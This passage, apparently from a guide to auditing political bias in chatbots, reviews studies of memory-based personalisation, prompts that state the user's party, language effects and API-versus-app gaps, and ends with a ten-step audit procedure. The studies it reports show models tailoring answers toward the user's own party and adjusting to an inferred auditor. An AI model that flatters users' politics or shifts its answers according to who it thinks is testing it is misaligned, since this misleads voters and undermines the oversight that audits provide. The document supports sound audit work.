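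Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, each twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered where the Senate candidates stood, whom to vote for, the administration's record and nearby campaign events. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). They read the four answers to each question side by side, in shuffled order, and were not told which were generated with memory on.

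The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers with the same memory setting. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Chance alone would rarely produce either result (p < 0.001 and p < 0.05).

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen answer with memory would favour the user's party more than one without memory about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two illustrated examples are far from typical. In one, for a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

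The other example shows why the 0.12 figure needs careful reading. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved the answer towards the user's party but also made it more balanced. The researchers describe their result as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but a larger gap between the two settings doesn't by itself show that answers with memory are further from neutral. To show that, they would need to compare the absolute scores in each setting.

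The judges found an open recommendation to vote for a particular candidate in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both answers were given with memory on, but with only two cases, that could easily be chance. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Answers with memory were also 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the researchers' post quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026). If they are right about emphasis, this is hidden slant as we have defined it, at least in the answers that set out both candidates' cases.

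The researchers warn that the results are preliminary and the numbers may change. The comparison could also miss some tailoring, because ChatGPT can often still access a user's name and rough location with memory off. On the other hand, judges who see four answers side by side may notice differences that a voter who sees only one would miss.

Memory contains many things besides politics, so an audit of real accounts can't easily show what caused a change in the answers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a more controlled design, in which the auditor plants one short memory at a time. Some memories state a party, and others state an occupation that only hints at one, such as college professor or real estate broker. One says that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, which should make no difference. If the answers change as much with the houseplant memory as with the occupation,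 politics isn't the cause.

### When the model guesses who is testing it

Users can also reveal their politics in the request. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested the effect of this using 30,990 multiple-choice responses from six models, all now old. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same with "progressive Democrat". For 500 survey questions on which the parties' supporters differ strongly, they checked whether the model's choice was closer to Republicans' or Democrats' answers.

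| Description of the person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. On the main measure of distance, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left, and the rightward shift was larger in every model. Because the main test treats each model as one unit, its result of p = 0.031 is the smallest two-sided value that six models can produce.

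The direction of this asymmetry is convincing, but the ratio of eight isn't very stable, because it comes from dividing by a leftward shift of only 0.010. When the researchers averaged four runs, that shift fell to zero. The models also had less room to move left because they started on the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a prompt with no description of the user isn't neutral either. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75 percent of the time with no description, 87 percent for the progressive Democrat and 19 percent for the conservative Republican. When asked to describe the user, the models said a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of responses, usually because of the multiple-choice format. On this view, part of the left-wing lean in standard audits comes from models inferring that the user is an academic and tailoring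 their answers to suit.

Tailoring to an assumed academic user may explain part of the lean, but probably not most of it. When the prompt described the person as a retiree or an ordinary American, answers to the 30 most partisan questions moved only about 0.03 to the right, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to academics, describing the person as a retiree should have moved them more. The models also placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves accept that the lean without a description is real.

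The wording is also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. The researchers think following instructions almost certainly explains some of the shift, but not all of it.

An audit score from one prompt therefore describes how the model treats one kind of user. Auditors should vary who is asking and report both the lean when the user isn't described and how far it shifts when the user is. They should also check whether the model inferred the user's politics, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the model treats everyone alike or that it failed to infer the user's views. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users reveal their views over seven turns before asking the test question. On political topics, they then ask the model to place them on a scale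 from 0 to 10.

Törnberg and Schimmel's questions forced a choice, so the large shifts in the answers don't show how much a two-sided answer would change. The Princeton result suggests that answers change much less in ordinary use, at least when the model has to rely on memory.

### Other languages and other products

A model's lean can also depend on the language of the question. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used matching English and Chinese prompts to have four models, now old, write texts on 60 issues concerning the US and China. On issues concerning China, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were entirely favourable rose from 10.9 percent in English to 30.2 percent in Chinese. For Llama 3.3, an American model, it rose from 7.0 to 16.7 percent. Across all 60 issues, changing the language altered the mix of stances slightly more than switching between American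 and Chinese models did. As in the Swedish study, the stance labels apply to whole texts and don't measure the balance within them.

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a program send requests directly. The public mostly uses apps, which add their own instructions and features. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the apps. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to the API requests didn't close the accuracy gap.

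None of those tests measured political slant, but they give good reason not to assume that an API result holds for the app. Results can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional ideas, found that a model's behaviour reversed within two months under the same API name.

### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines these precautions with the measures from earlier sections.

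1. **Choose the standard of balance and the features to test before collecting any answers.** The default from earlier is proportional treatment for facts and equal treatment for values.
2. **Choose the topics.** Use at least 40, and a few hundred if small leans matter. Take half the proposals from each political camp, including rules that each camp wants and rules that it wants to repeal. Count closely related questions as one topic.
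3. **Ask a two-sided question about each topic in the original and the reversed wording.** Use the product and the languages that the public uses, and record the date, the model version and the settings.
4. **Vary the user.** Include users who reveal nothing, left-wing users, right-wing users and users with an irrelevant detail such as the houseplant. Start a new conversation for every answer, and run each combination at least five times. With 40 topics, this takes 40 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 answers.
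5. **Label each sentence as side A, side B or neither.** Check a sample by hand for each side separately.
6. **Measure every answer.** Record the word index, which side comes first, which comes last and which has an unanswered rebuttal. Calculate the hedge gap among claims with similar evidence. If AI judges score the framing, use at least two from different companies and test them on planted slants first.
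7. **Average the runs and both wordings into one signed score per topic for each feature.** Do this separately for each kind of user, and don't add different features together.
8. **Test each feature across topics.** Start with the users who reveal nothing. Use the sign test, leaving out topics that score exactly zero, and apply Holm's correction to every test. Report the confidence interval and the smallest lean that the audit could reliably detect.
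9. **Test for tailoring.** Compare the gap between left-wing and right-wing users' answers with the gap between repeated answers to the same kind of user. Report the mean signed score, the mean absolute score and the lean towards the user's own side.
10. **Read the answers with the largest scores and some with scores near zero.** Ask people from both camps whether the evidence justifies the differences, and publish the answers so that others can check.
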